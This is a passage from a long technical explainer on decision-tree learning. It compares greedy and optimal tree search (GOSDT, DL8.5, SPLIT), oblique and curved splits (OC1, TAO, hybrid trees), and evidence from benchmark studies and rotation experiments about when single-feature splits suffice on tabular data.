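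Dynamic programming saves further work by solving each subproblem once and storing the answer. After a split, the best tree for one side does not depend on the best tree for the other, so the program can find each separately. The same group can also be reached by making the same splits in a different order. Applicants with "income below 30, then age below 25" are the same people as those with "age below 25, then income below 30". Four conditions can come in 24 orders, but the program needs to find the best tree for the resulting group only once.

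DL8.5, another widely used program, combines the same two ideas but minimises training errors within a depth limit, with no penalty per leaf. *Interpretable Quantile Regression by Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) describes how DL8.5 passes an error budget down the tree. If the best tree so far makes 40 errors and one side of a new candidate already makes 30, the other side has to make fewer than ten, or the program drops the candidate. DL8.5 also stores failed searches with their budgets, so it does not repeat them with the same budget or a smaller one. It identifies a repeated group by its list of conditions, whereas GOSDT compares the cases themselves, so it also detects when different conditions select the same cases.

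### Why the general problem is hard

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding optimal trees is NP-hard. An example shows why no shortcut is likely to work for every table. Suppose a council wants to build as few fire stations as possible while keeping every village within reach of one. The council can represent this as a table with one row per village, all in class A, and one dummy row in class B. Each possible site is a yes-or-no feature for whether the row is within reach of that site, and the dummy row's value is always no.

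A tree without errors must separate the dummy from every village. The answer for the dummy is no at each question on its path, so the answer for every village must be yes for at least one of them. This means the sites on that path cover all the villages. Conversely, any set of sites that covers all the villages gives a perfect tree that tests those sites one after another. The smallest perfect tree therefore has exactly as many questions as the council needs stations. Choosing the stations is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for finding the smallest tree would also solve set cover quickly.

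The tree in this example may need to be very deep. But people can read only shallow trees, and if the depth is fixed at a small number, (2k)^h grows much more slowly with the number of questions. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) found that optimal trees of depth four were practical to compute for 100,000 cases with about 250 yes/no questions, or a million cases with about 150. They advise against going much beyond depth five.

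### Looking ahead near the top

SPLIT is a compromise between the two kinds of search. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, designed it to search thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves. In their main experiments the trees could have a depth of up to five, and the program looked ahead two levels. It works as follows:

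1. It considers all combinations of questions for the first two levels, using GOSDT's branch and bound to skip the hopeless ones.
2. For each group of cases that such a combination produces, it quickly grows a greedy tree with the remaining three levels and uses that tree's errors and leaf penalties as the group's score.
3. It keeps the top part with the best total score.
4. It throws away the greedy trees below that top part and replaces each one with an optimal tree for the same cases.

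Looking ahead one level is enough for the chessboard. The program tries a split at x = 0.5, grows a greedy tree in each half, and finds that a split at y = 0.5 makes both halves pure. Looking ahead two levels would usually fail on a pattern that depends on whether an odd number of four features are high, because two correct splits still leave a chessboard, in which the greedy stage finds no useful split.

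With 100 yes/no questions and a depth of five, the worst-case work falls by a factor of roughly 100², or 10,000. Measured savings are smaller because GOSDT already skips many trees. Even so, Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster than other programs of its kind. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. LicketySPLIT, a faster version that repeats a one-level lookahead at every split, took about one second. The new programs were sometimes slower than GOSDT for very small trees, but every program finished those in about a second.

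Although SPLIT is faster, its errors on new cases were close to GOSDT's for trees of similar size. In some tests that varied the lookahead depth, a less thorough search did slightly better on new cases. To see why greedy choices do little harm near the leaves, Babbar and colleagues examined near-best trees for six datasets (a variant of SPLIT can list such trees). The share of splits that a greedy program would also have chosen generally rose with depth. Mistakes near the top matter more because every split below them divides the groups they create.

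### The gap on real data

Babbar and colleagues cite an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps of up to ten points on some datasets. Van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest comparison behind that average, using 109 public datasets, each with two classes, 250 to 100,000 cases, and at most 50 features. The greedy and optimal programs worked from the same yes/no questions, with numerical features cut at ten thresholds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search method. The researchers tested the trees with five-fold cross-validation and tuned the size of both kinds on the training data.

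When optimal trees and CART had the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Earlier studies disagreed because those that found no advantage for optimal trees had usually let CART grow much deeper. A readable tree has to be small, so the comparison at equal depth is the relevant one.

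Part of the advantage comes from what each program minimises. Suppose 80 applicants in a group repaid and 20 defaulted, and a split produces one group of 50 repayers and another with 30 repayers and 20 defaulters. The tree still predicts repayment for both groups, so the number of errors stays at 20, even though the split has separated out a group with no defaulters. Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24 to reflect this progress, which is why greedy programs need it. An optimal program evaluates the finished tree, so it can minimise errors directly. When van der Linden and colleagues made it minimise Gini impurity instead, its trees were significantly less accurate on new cases.

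More data did not close the gap between CART and optimal trees at a fixed depth. The researchers generated data from random trees of depth three. With more than 1,000 cases, optimal trees and unlimited CART trees both classified every new case correctly, but CART used 11 leaves where eight were enough. CART with a depth limit levelled off at 98 percent accuracy because, beyond a certain point, extra cases only reinforced the same greedy choices. Even a limit of four was too low for it to recover the true tree.

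Three large real datasets, with between 44,000 and 940,000 cases, showed the same pattern. CART without a limit kept improving as the data grew, but its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. On electricity price records, with 10,000 training cases, it was about as accurate as an optimal tree with eight leaves but used more than a hundred. On generated data with a slanted boundary and little noise, unlimited CART was more accurate than the small optimal trees, because eight leaves are too few to follow such a boundary closely, whatever search method is used.

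Optimal trees have a reputation for overfitting because a thorough search has more opportunities to fit random patterns in the data. Van der Linden and colleagues saw this on small samples when they did not tune the tree size. With tuning, optimal trees handled artificially added noise better than greedy trees.

*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, September 2026) reports a smaller comparison that covers both accuracy and size. It introduces TREVIS, a program that trains a neural network on 20,000 random trees so that each tree corresponds to a point in a continuous space. TREVIS then searches that space for points predicted to give accurate trees with few leaves, and converts the best points back into ordinary trees. The researchers tested it on 18 datasets, with trees limited to a depth of five. They measured weighted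 F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each class. The table gives their averages for programs using the same yes/no questions, and a second average, calculated from their results, that leaves out one dataset of German credit applicants.

| Program | Weighted F1, all 18 datasets | Without German credit | Average leaves, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.832 | 0.847 | 11.9 |
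| DL8.5 | 0.851 | 0.855 | 19.4 |
| GOSDT (faster variant) | 0.841 | 0.846 | 11.1 |
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 0.846 | 8.9 |

DL8.5 was the most accurate but built by far the largest trees, as expected of a program with no penalty per leaf. TREVIS matched GOSDT's accuracy with about two fewer leaves. It took about eight minutes per dataset on average, compared with 16 minutes for GOSDT and about a hundredth of a second for CART.

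The whole average advantage of GOSDT and TREVIS over CART, and more than half of DL8.5's, comes from the German credit data. CART scored 0.580 there, about what predicting the more common outcome for every applicant would score, while the other three scored between 0.749 and 0.774. Fidone and colleagues chose CART's settings using only 80 of the dataset's 1,000 applicants, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the result as well as greedy search could. The 109 datasets of van der Linden and colleagues are much better evidence for the size of the gap.

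## Stars, galaxies and handwritten digits: splits that combine features

One oblique split can replace a long series of single-feature splits if a program can find it. In 1994, Murthy and colleagues published OC1 (Oblique Classifier 1), a program that searches for oblique splits, and tested it on telescope images, medical records and artificial patterns.

### Why oblique splits are hard to find

An axis-aligned split divides the cases at a gap between neighbouring values of one feature. With n cases and d features there are at most n × d such splits, so a program can try them all. There are far more oblique splits, which combine features. With two features, a line through any two points can shift or tilt slightly to leave each point on either side, which gives four different splits. With d features, a flat boundary through any d points can move slightly to give 2^d splits. The number of oblique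 splits is therefore at most 2^d × C(n, d), where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d points from n.

For 100 cases with ten features, there are 1,000 axis-aligned splits and up to 1,024 × 17.3 trillion, or about 18 quadrillion, oblique ones. This upper bound counts many splits more than once. If the points lie in no special arrangement, there are about 17.5 trillion distinct oblique splits, and a program that tried a million a second would need 200 days to choose the split at a single node.

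Heath proved in 1992 that finding the oblique split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so there is unlikely to be a fast way to find it exactly. The difficulty comes from counting errors. A program can quickly find the split that minimises the total distance of the misclassified points from the boundary, but then one distant outlier can matter more than a dozen misclassified points close to the boundary.

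### How OC1 searches

CART's authors had already proposed a method in 1984, CART with linear combinations, which adjusts the weights in the sum one after another until no change helps. It has no random steps, so if it gets stuck at a poor split, running it again does not help. OC1 adds randomness. At each node of the tree, it works as follows:

1. It finds the best single-feature split and starts from there.
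2. It changes one coefficient (a weight or the threshold) at a time and keeps the others fixed. Each case switches sides at one particular value of that coefficient, so the program sorts these values and tries the gaps between them, just as it would for an ordinary feature.
3. When no single change lowers the impurity, it picks a random direction in which all the coefficients change together and finds the best distance to move. If this helps, it returns to the previous step. After five failed jumps it gives up.
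4. It repeats the search from random starting positions, with 20 starts in all, and keeps the best result.
5. It uses the oblique split only if its impurity is lower than that of the best single-feature split.

The eight loan applicants show why the jumps are necessary. The best single-feature split is "income below 30", which puts only F on the wrong side. If the program gives age a weight a, the question becomes "is income + a × age below 30?". Once a rises above 0.09, C moves to the repayers' side, and once it falls below −0.09, D moves to the defaulters' side. Both changes make the split worse, and no other value of a makes it better. Changing only the threshold doesn't help either, so the search is stuck. A jump that raises both the weight of age by 1 and the threshold by 44 leads to "is income plus age below 74?", which separates the two classes perfectly.

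OC1 tries oblique splits only at nodes with at least twice as many cases as features. With 14 features, a flat boundary can separate almost any 15 points however they are labelled, so a perfect split of so few cases isn't evidence of a real pattern.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in size

The largest of the six real datasets had 4,192 faint objects from telescope images. The program had to tell stars from galaxies using 14 measurements that astronomers had chosen. The table gives accuracy on new cases for four of the datasets, with the average number of leaves in brackets.

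| Program | Dim stars and galaxies | Breast cancer | Boston house prices | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 95.0% (13) | 96.2% (3) | 82.4% (7) | 74.4% (5) |
| OC1, single-feature splits only | 94.0% (29) | 94.5% (6) | 81.8% (9) | 73.8% (11) |
| CART | 94.2% (30) | 95.0% (12) | 82.1% (15) | 73.9% (12) |
| C4.5 | 93.3% (78) | 95.3% (10) | 83.2% (28) | 71.4% (56) |

The second row differs from the first only in the shape of the splits, so it gives the cleanest comparison. Oblique splits added one percentage point of accuracy on the stars and galaxies. On diabetes they added 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between repetitions of the experiment. The gain on real data was mostly in smaller trees. Over all six datasets, OC1 averaged 90.3 percent accuracy with about six leaves per tree, while CART averaged 89.6 percent with more than 14.

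Counting leaves exaggerates that gain. Murthy and colleagues point out that an oblique tree with fewer leaves can still contain more information, because each of its questions is more complicated. A tree with 13 leaves has 12 questions. If each question uses all 14 measurements, it has 14 weights and a threshold, so a reader faces 12 × 15 = 180 numbers. CART's tree has 30 leaves and 29 questions, each with one feature and one threshold, for a total of 58 items, about a third as many.

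The same problem affects a common argument for oblique trees. *Using Oblique Decision Trees for the Morphological Classification of Galaxies*, which extends OC1 to classifying galaxies by shape, uses Occam's razor to argue that if two trees fit the training data equally well, the one with fewer nodes should do better on new cases. That is reasonable when the nodes are equally complicated, but a node with 14 adjustable weights can fit many more chance patterns in the data than a node with one threshold.

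Murthy and colleagues also measured how much the random steps helped on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. One of the three datasets was the ten-feature problem that a single oblique split solves perfectly. Another was a chessboard turned at an angle, with 2,000 points in eight classes, for which the smallest perfect tree has eight leaves. They did not prune these trees, since the labels contained no mistakes.

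| Search method | Ten features, one flat boundary | Rotated chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 without randomness | 89.8% (67) | 98.4% (36) |
| OC1 with up to 20 jumps | 91.5% (55) | 99.3% (20) |
| OC1 with 20 restarts | 95.0% (26) | 99.6% (12) |
| OC1 with both | 97.2% (14) | 99.8% (9) |
| LMDT | 99.7% (2) | 95.7% (70) |

Without randomness, OC1 built a tree with 67 leaves for a problem that needs two. It found the right split consistently only when the researchers allowed 200 jumps from each of ten starting positions. LMDT, an older program that goes through the cases repeatedly and adjusts all the weights together, found that split easily but did badly on the chessboard. Allowing oblique splits therefore removes one source of loss but can introduce another, because the search for them often fails.

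### Revising the whole tree

OC1 is still greedy, since it never revises a split after building the branches below it. *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018) introduced tree alternating optimization (TAO), which fixes the shape of the tree and then improves its splits in turn. For oblique trees, TAO usually starts with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random splits.

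Suppose 100 training cases reach a node. The program sends each case down both branches, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. Perhaps 60 cases get the right class only on the left and 25 only on the right, while the other 15 do equally well on either side and can be ignored. The node's question should send the 60 left and the 25 right. This is a two-class problem with 85 cases, which the program can solve approximately with logistic regression, a standard method of fitting a weighted sum. Leaves predict the majority class as usual. Nodes at the same level never share a case, so the program can revise them independently. It repeats its passes through the whole tree until the training error stops falling.

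Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali proved that the revised tree makes no more training errors than the original and is no larger. It may still not be the best tree, because the process, like OC1's adjustments, can stop when no change to a single node helps but changing two nodes together would.

To keep the questions short, TAO minimises

training loss + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all weights).

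If a feature contributes little to a split, keeping its weight adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so the program sets the weight to exactly zero. A split that uses few of the available features is called sparse. If every weight at a node becomes zero, the split sends all cases the same way and the program removes it. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller tree whose splits use fewer features.

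In *Non-Greedy Algorithms for Decision Tree Optimization*, Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues compared TAO with seven other programs on 20 classification datasets. The table gives TAO's results for axis-aligned and oblique trees on eight of those datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Axis-aligned: accuracy | Depth | Leaves | Oblique: accuracy | Depth | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pixels | 784 | 88.5% | 19 | 900 | 94.7% | 8 | 178 |
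| Handwritten digits, neural network features | 800 | 93.5% | 17 | 484 | 98.2% | 8 | 167 |
| Digits written with a pen on a tablet | 16 | 92.5% | 15 | 177 | 96.8% | 8 | 146 |
| Printed letters | 16 | 86.4% | 27 | 1,550 | 90.4% | 11 | 1,077 |
| Balance scale | 4 | 82.2% | 7 | 25 | 94.7% | 4 | 10 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 93.2% | 14 | 50 | 93.3% | 4 | 15 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 95.9% | 3 | 5 | 97.7% | 3 | 8 |
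| Image segments | 19 | 96.2% | 14 | 38 | 96.5% | 8 | 135 |

Across the 20 datasets, the median gain from oblique splits was 1.8 percentage points. The gain was more than three points on eight datasets, six of which contain handwriting, letters or sensor signals. Oblique trees had fewer leaves on 13 of the 20.

The results on the digits show that a better search and better splits are both needed. With single-feature splits, TAO was only half a point more accurate than CART. OC1, which searched greedily for oblique splits, reached only 74.3 percent accuracy. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) attributes the long dominance of axis-aligned trees to such greedy training, which produces large oblique trees that are often no more accurate than axis-aligned ones.

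The comparison calls for some caution because it comes from the group that developed TAO, and the researchers ran OC1 with its single-feature splits switched off, which removes its safeguard. OC1 scored 81.1 percent on breast cancer in their test but 96.2 percent in the 1994 study, so their figures understate what it can do on small tables.

The gains also depend on the depth of the starting tree. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the comparison, reported that oblique trees of depth four scored 91.6 percent on a table of car ratings, worse than the 96.7 percent for axis-aligned trees. The later version used oblique trees of depth seven, which reached 98.0 percent.

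### Why single pixels make poor questions

Each digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Testing one pixel shows only whether there is ink at that spot, and the result can change if somebody writes the same digit slightly further left or at a different angle. Many pixels together are informative, but a tree of depth 19 that tests one pixel per split can use at most 19 of the 784 for each prediction.

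A simplified example shows how much accuracy a tree can lose by testing one pixel at a time. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 49 yes/no pixels, each indicating the correct class 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A tree of depth eight can test at most eight pixels per image, so even with unlimited data it is right only 71 percent of the time. A single oblique split that takes a majority vote of all 49 pixels is right about 92 percent of the time. An axis-aligned tree would need up to 2⁴⁹ leaves to use them all. Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent, so these figures don't apply to the digits, but there too a tree that tests one pixel at a time can use no more pixels per image than its depth.

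The second row of the results table supports this explanation. Its features come from a small neural network already trained to recognise digits, and each combines many pixels. Single-feature splits on them reached 93.5 percent, five points more than on raw pixels. However, that tree is no easier to understand, because a question such as "is network feature 212 above 0.4?" means nothing to most readers.

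### Whether oblique trees stay readable

Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that oblique trees are much more accurate "while remaining small and interpretable". They measure size by depth and number of leaves, which doesn't account for how many features each split uses. Their oblique tree for the digit images has about 177 splits. If each used every pixel, the tree would contain almost 139,000 weights. The penalty removes some of them, but the comparison doesn't give the number of features per split, so we can't tell from it whether a person could read the tree. With images, at least, a program can draw each split's weights as a picture showing where ink counts for one branch or the other.

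Ordinary tables lack this advantage, and their columns often have different units, so adding them makes little sense. The question "is income plus age below 74?" treats one more year of age as equal to 1,000 more in income, and a rejected applicant could reasonably ask why. A split on diabetes data might add blood glucose, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The weights are also hard to interpret because they depend on the units. If the lender records income in single units instead of thousands, the weight of income falls from 1 to 0.001, although the rule stays the same.

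Some weighted sums are familiar, though. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses oblique trees to plan bridge maintenance. Engineers already summarise a bridge's condition in a health index, a weighted sum, and start repairs when it crosses a threshold. An oblique split has the same form, so engineers can readily interpret it.

Taking logarithms of the features can turn an awkward weighted sum into a natural quantity, such as a product or ratio. In the balance scale dataset, the features are the weight on each side and its distance from the centre, and the scale tips left if left weight × left distance exceeds right weight × right distance. A flat boundary in the original features can only approximate this rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so after taking logarithms the boundary is exactly flat,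 and two oblique splits separate "left", "balanced" and "right" without error. Similarly, a split on log debt minus log income is a split on the ratio of debt to income, which lenders already use. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) uses this method to learn products and ratios automatically.

That paper also argues that existing oblique tree programs can't make their splits sparse efficiently. TAO does make sparse splits, so the disagreement is about whether it does so efficiently. On the digit images, oblique TAO took 1,200 to 1,400 seconds, which is not prohibitive, though CART took only 200 to 400.

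Using fewer features need not reduce accuracy. For images from the Hubble Space Telescope, Murthy and colleagues selected two of 20 features before running OC1, and the trees became simpler and more accurate. A split on two features is also easy to show, because it is a straight line on a chart. For this reason, Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, accept two-feature splits, although they consider oblique splits on many features hard to interpret for most datasets. Two features are not always enough. GUIDE, a greedy program with a two-feature option, reached only 73.8 percent accuracy on the digit images, although its greedy search may be part of the reason.

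ter Horst (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined the readability of oblique trees in a practical setting. Policy analysts often simulate thousands of possible futures and then look for simple rules that describe when a policy fails. ter Horst compared six oblique programs on artificial shapes and then applied the best one to a model of the European Union's energy transition, alongside CART and two other established methods. The oblique program sometimes matched the statistical performance of the established methods, but its rules were more fragmented and harder to understand. On the energy model, the complicated rules turned out to be one-factor rules in disguise, so the extra weights made them longer without adding any insight.

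This is good evidence that oblique splits can make a tree harder to read for no benefit. But ter Horst tested only greedy programs that did not make their splits sparse, and notes that better optimised trees with sparse splits might do better. A penalty like TAO's is meant to remove the kind of superfluous weights that obscured those rules. Sparse oblique splits have also become useful in forests. *Vectorized Dynamic Histograms for Sparse Oblique Forests* (Lubonja, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are part of the top-ranked configuration of Google's Yggdrasil library.

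### Questions about curves and similar cases

A split can also become more powerful by using more than one threshold on a single feature. Suppose both very young and very old drivers have many accidents. An ordinary tree needs two splits on age to separate them from the rest. Upadhya and Cohen's shape generalized trees need only one, because each node has a learned curve over a single feature and sends a case left wherever the curve is at or below zero. The reader sees a chart of age, coloured to show which ranges go left and which go right.

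To learn a curve, their program grows a small CART tree on one feature to divide that feature's values into ranges. It assigns each range to one of two branches, then moves ranges between the branches one at a time as long as this lowers the impurity. It does this for every feature and keeps the best curve. An ordinary threshold is a special case of a curve, so the split is always at least as good as CART's on the same training cases.

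Upadhya and Cohen tested the trees on 26 datasets at depths of two to six. At the best depth for each dataset, average accuracy on new cases was 85.2 percent for CART, 86.3 percent for the trees with curves and 87.8 percent for trees whose nodes could have three branches. Part of the three-way trees' gain comes from size, since a three-way tree of depth six can have 729 leaves, compared with 64 for an ordinary tree. In a fairer comparison, three-way trees of depth four, with at most 81 leaves, averaged 85.9 percent and CART trees of depth six averaged 85.1 percent.

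They also tried curved regions over two features. On the 23 datasets that the two-feature oblique programs could handle in the available memory, these trees averaged 91.4 percent, compared with 89.6 percent for BiCART, a greedy program that uses straight lines over two features. CART's 85.2 percent comes from a different set of datasets, so it isn't directly comparable with either figure.

Curves over one feature solve a different problem from oblique splits. They help when the feature's effect rises and falls. In one tree for a dataset of eye movements, three nodes would each have needed at least three more splits in an ordinary tree. The boundaries are still parallel to the axes, so the tree needs a staircase of splits to approximate a slanted line, and no curve over x alone gives a useful first split on the chessboard. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that a curve may be harder to understand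 than a threshold, and they have not tested this with people.

Hybrid trees can use a different kind of split at each node. In *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits*, Landi, Cascione and Guidotti (2025) combine single-feature splits, oblique splits on two features, and comparisons with real training cases. A comparison tests whether a new case is within a certain distance of one example, or whether it is closer to one example than to another. The distance can depend on all the features or only a few relevant ones. At each node, the program tries every kind of split and keeps the one that lowers the impurity most.

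For the loan data, a question might be "is this applicant within 15 of applicant E?". E has an income of 45 and an age of 36, and D has an income of 34 and an age of 43. The distance between them is √(11² + 7²), or about 13, so D's answer is yes. A lender could show a customer the case used for comparison, which is more concrete than a list of weights. But the distance still combines thousands of income with years of age, so the problem of units remains.

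Landi and colleagues tested hybrid trees on 25 datasets using macro F1, a version of the F1 score that gives each class equal weight. The hybrids ranked above trees that used only one kind of split, had fewer nodes than ordinary trees, and did not differ significantly from ensembles such as random forests. But with about 17 models and 25 datasets, two models' average ranks had to differ by more than four places to be significantly different, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for the ensembles.

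Hybrid splits were modestly better than single-feature splits. At the top of the tree, they lowered impurity by an average of 0.20 compared with 0.18 on the smaller datasets, and by 0.23 compared with 0.21 on the larger ones. These figures do not show that the hybrid program predicts better on new cases, because it can always choose the single-feature split and so cannot do worse on the training data at this node. The wider search also makes training much slower, with an average time of 390 seconds compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary tree. Landi and colleagues count nodes to measure interpretability and leave tests with human readers to future work.

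## Ordinary data tables, as recorded and after rotation

Ordinary tables have columns such as age, income and blood pressure. How much accuracy axis-aligned trees lose on them depends on how often the boundaries between real classes slant. After their experiment with artificial boundaries, Setzu and Ruggieri tried to measure this on 57 public datasets, keeping only the numerical columns. The datasets range from 68 cases to almost 10 million, and from a handful of features to thousands.

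### Testing pairs of features

For each pair of features in a dataset, they trained three linear classifiers, one on each feature alone and one on both. A linear classifier is a threshold when it uses one feature and a straight line, which can slant, when it uses two. They counted the line as better if its accuracy was more than 2 percent higher than that of the better threshold. For example, if the better threshold was 70 percent accurate, the line had to be more than 71.4 percent accurate. They weighted every dataset equally, however many pairs it contained.

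The slanted line won on fewer than 16 percent of pairs, and on fewer than 8 percent when the required improvement was 5 percent. Setzu and Ruggieri conclude that the boundaries in these datasets are mostly parallel to the axes.

The test is too rough to support that conclusion firmly, because it covers only pairs of features and straight lines. Suppose a table has ten features and the class depends only on whether income plus age exceeds some value. One oblique split is perfect, but only one of the 45 pairs would show this. If many features each matter a little, every pair may fail the test. Suppose the class depends on whether the sum of 50 independent, normally distributed features is above zero. The best threshold on one feature is right 54.5 percent of the time and the best line on two features 56.4 percent, a relative improvement of 3.5 percent. Every pair therefore fails the 5 percent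 test, although a single oblique split on all 50 features makes no errors.

The test can also find slanted boundaries where there are none. Suppose points are spread evenly over a square, and a class contains only those where both features exceed 0.5. The best single threshold classifies 75 percent of points correctly and the best slanted line 92 percent, so the test favors the line, but an ordinary tree with two questions classifies every point correctly. Setzu and Ruggieri themselves call the measure weak, and the 16 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often oblique splits would help.

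### A contest between two kinds of tree

They also compared CART with the oblique program from their artificial experiment on the same 57 datasets. They report that CART was more accurate on 49 datasets and the oblique tree on eight, although six of the 49 are ties to three decimal places. Average accuracy on new cases was 84.4 percent for CART and 72.0 percent for the oblique tree.

Some of the oblique tree's scores are implausibly low. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, it was right 36 percent of the time, while always guessing the lower income would be right about three quarters of the time. On the Pima diabetes data it scored 37 percent, and always guessing "no diabetes" would score 65. It was right less than half the time on nine datasets in all. These low scores raise the average gap to 12 percentage points, compared with a median gap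 of six.

The training scores suggest that something was wrong with the oblique-tree program or its settings. CART averaged 93.2 percent on the training data and the oblique tree only 81.1 percent, even though the oblique program could have chosen CART's split at every node. Landi and colleagues note that a smaller gain in purity at one node sometimes leads to a better final tree, but that is unlikely to explain an average loss of 12 points.

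Training accuracy was low, which is evidence against overfitting, the explanation Setzu and Ruggieri give, because overfitting raises training accuracy. Both kinds of tree also lost about the same amount of accuracy, nine points, between the training data and new cases.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues used three of the same two-class datasets to compare TAO, the program that repeatedly revises a whole tree, with older methods. The blood donation data has slightly different columns in the two studies.

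| Dataset | CART, 57-dataset study | Oblique tree, 57-dataset study | CART, TAO comparison | Oblique tree, TAO comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 90.4% | 66.9% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Breast cancer | 94.8% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 97.7% |
| Blood donations | 77.3% | 49.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% |

The two studies' results for CART are within about two points of each other, but their results for oblique trees differ by 6 to 30 points. The contest therefore provides very little evidence about well-trained oblique trees.

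Better evidence suggests a small gain on most ordinary tables. The TAO comparison has results for both kinds of split on ten datasets that do not come from images, handwriting, letters or sensors. On these, oblique splits changed accuracy by −5 to +6 points, with a median gain of about one point. The largest loss was on the car ratings, where the oblique tree was probably too shallow.

The gain can be larger when the tree must be very small. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) compared trees with slanted splits to optimal axis-aligned trees on 30 public datasets, with a depth limit of two. The slanted trees were more accurate on new cases for 21 of the datasets, partly because an axis-aligned tree with four leaves can only roughly approximate a slanted boundary, and partly because each slanted split has more adjustable numbers.

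An older comparison had mixed results. In *Comparing Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees*, Yıldız and Alpaydın used 13 datasets to compare ID3, a single-feature predecessor of C4.5, with the oblique version of CART, which splits on weighted sums of features. ID3 was significantly more accurate on three datasets when CART used every feature in each split. When CART dropped features that contributed little, it was significantly more accurate than ID3 on three datasets and never significantly worse. Oblique trees can therefore perform poorly because they use too many features per split.

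### Whether cleaning explains the low correlations

Setzu and Ruggieri think that benchmark datasets favour single-feature trees because researchers remove correlated columns before publishing them. They found that the average correlation between features was low, at 0.2 or less, in half of the datasets.

But they measured the datasets only as published and did not compare any with an earlier, uncleaned version, so the cleaning itself is an assumption. Correlations could also be low because people who design a form or a survey avoid asking for the same thing twice.

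In at least one dataset, nobody removed the closely related columns. It describes wheat kernels by measurements such as area, perimeter and length, which naturally rise together. On one version of the task, the oblique tree raised accuracy from 83 to 98 percent, which fits the idea that related columns make oblique splits useful.

The comparison across datasets provides only weak support. The average correlation was 0.31 on the four datasets where oblique trees did much better and 0.20 on the eight where they did much worse, but correlations varied widely within both groups. A rank-based measure of correlation gives a larger difference, 0.45 compared with 0.04. Some results in the second group probably reflect the faulty training. The artificial data also showed that correlation can narrow the gap between the two kinds of tree as well as widen it.

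### Rotating the columns

A more direct test of whether the recorded columns matter is to replace them with mixtures of them and see which models get worse. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) did this by rotating the data in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*

The loan table shows what a rotation does. Turning it by 45 degrees replaces income and age with two new columns:

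u = (income + age)/√2 and v = (age − income)/√2.

Rotation loses no information, since income can be recovered as (u − v)/√2, and it preserves the distances between applicants. But the question "is income below 30?" becomes "is u − v below 42.4?", an oblique split. Conversely, "is income plus age below 74?" becomes "is u below 52.3?", which needs only one column. If real boundaries ran at random angles, a random rotation would make some easier for a tree to fit and others harder, and trees would do no worse on average.

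If the class boundaries follow the original columns, rotation can severely reduce a tree's accuracy. Suppose a table has 20 independent, normally distributed columns, and a question about one of them classifies every case correctly. After a random rotation, each new column is a mixture of all 20, and the best question about a single column classifies only about two thirds of cases correctly.

Grinsztajn and colleagues used 15 datasets on subjects such as electricity prices, credit and wine quality, with 5 to 54 numerical columns and at most 10,000 training cases. Each dataset had two equally common classes. The researchers first rescaled every column to follow a bell curve, so that columns with large units would not dominate the rotated data. They then applied the same random rotation to the training and test data.

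They compared random forests and boosted trees with two neural networks, a ResNet (a design borrowed from image recognition) and an FT-Transformer (which processes each column separately before combining them). To average over datasets of different difficulty, they rescaled accuracy so that the best model on each dataset scored 1 and a weak one scored 0. The averages therefore show the models' relative positions, not their differences in accuracy in percentage points.

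With the recorded columns, both kinds of tree ensemble were more accurate than both networks. After rotation, only the ResNet was as accurate as before, and the order reversed, with the ResNet first, the FT-Transformer second and the tree ensembles last.

Other researchers have found the same sensitivity. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced an early tabular foundation model, reports that boosted trees are highly sensitive to rotation, and that its own network is less sensitive but still does better on unrotated data. In *ExcelFormer* (2023), rotation again hurt tree models the most.

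The 2022 ranking of models on unrotated data is out of date, because networks pretrained on many tables have since outperformed tree ensembles on many datasets of this size. The comparison of the same trees before and after rotation still holds, and it is strong evidence that axis-aligned splits work far better on the recorded columns than on random mixtures of them.

The rotation result is weaker evidence that no oblique split would help. If a table has many boundaries along its columns and one important ratio, a random rotation would still make trees worse, even though an oblique split could capture the ratio. Grinsztajn and colleagues also left out any dataset on which a simple linear model came within 5 percent of both a ResNet and boosted trees. A linear model draws a single flat boundary, so this rule excluded datasets on which one oblique split would have done almost as well as those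 models. But they had no rule against correlated columns, so their own selection was not the kind of cleaning that Setzu and Ruggieri suspect.

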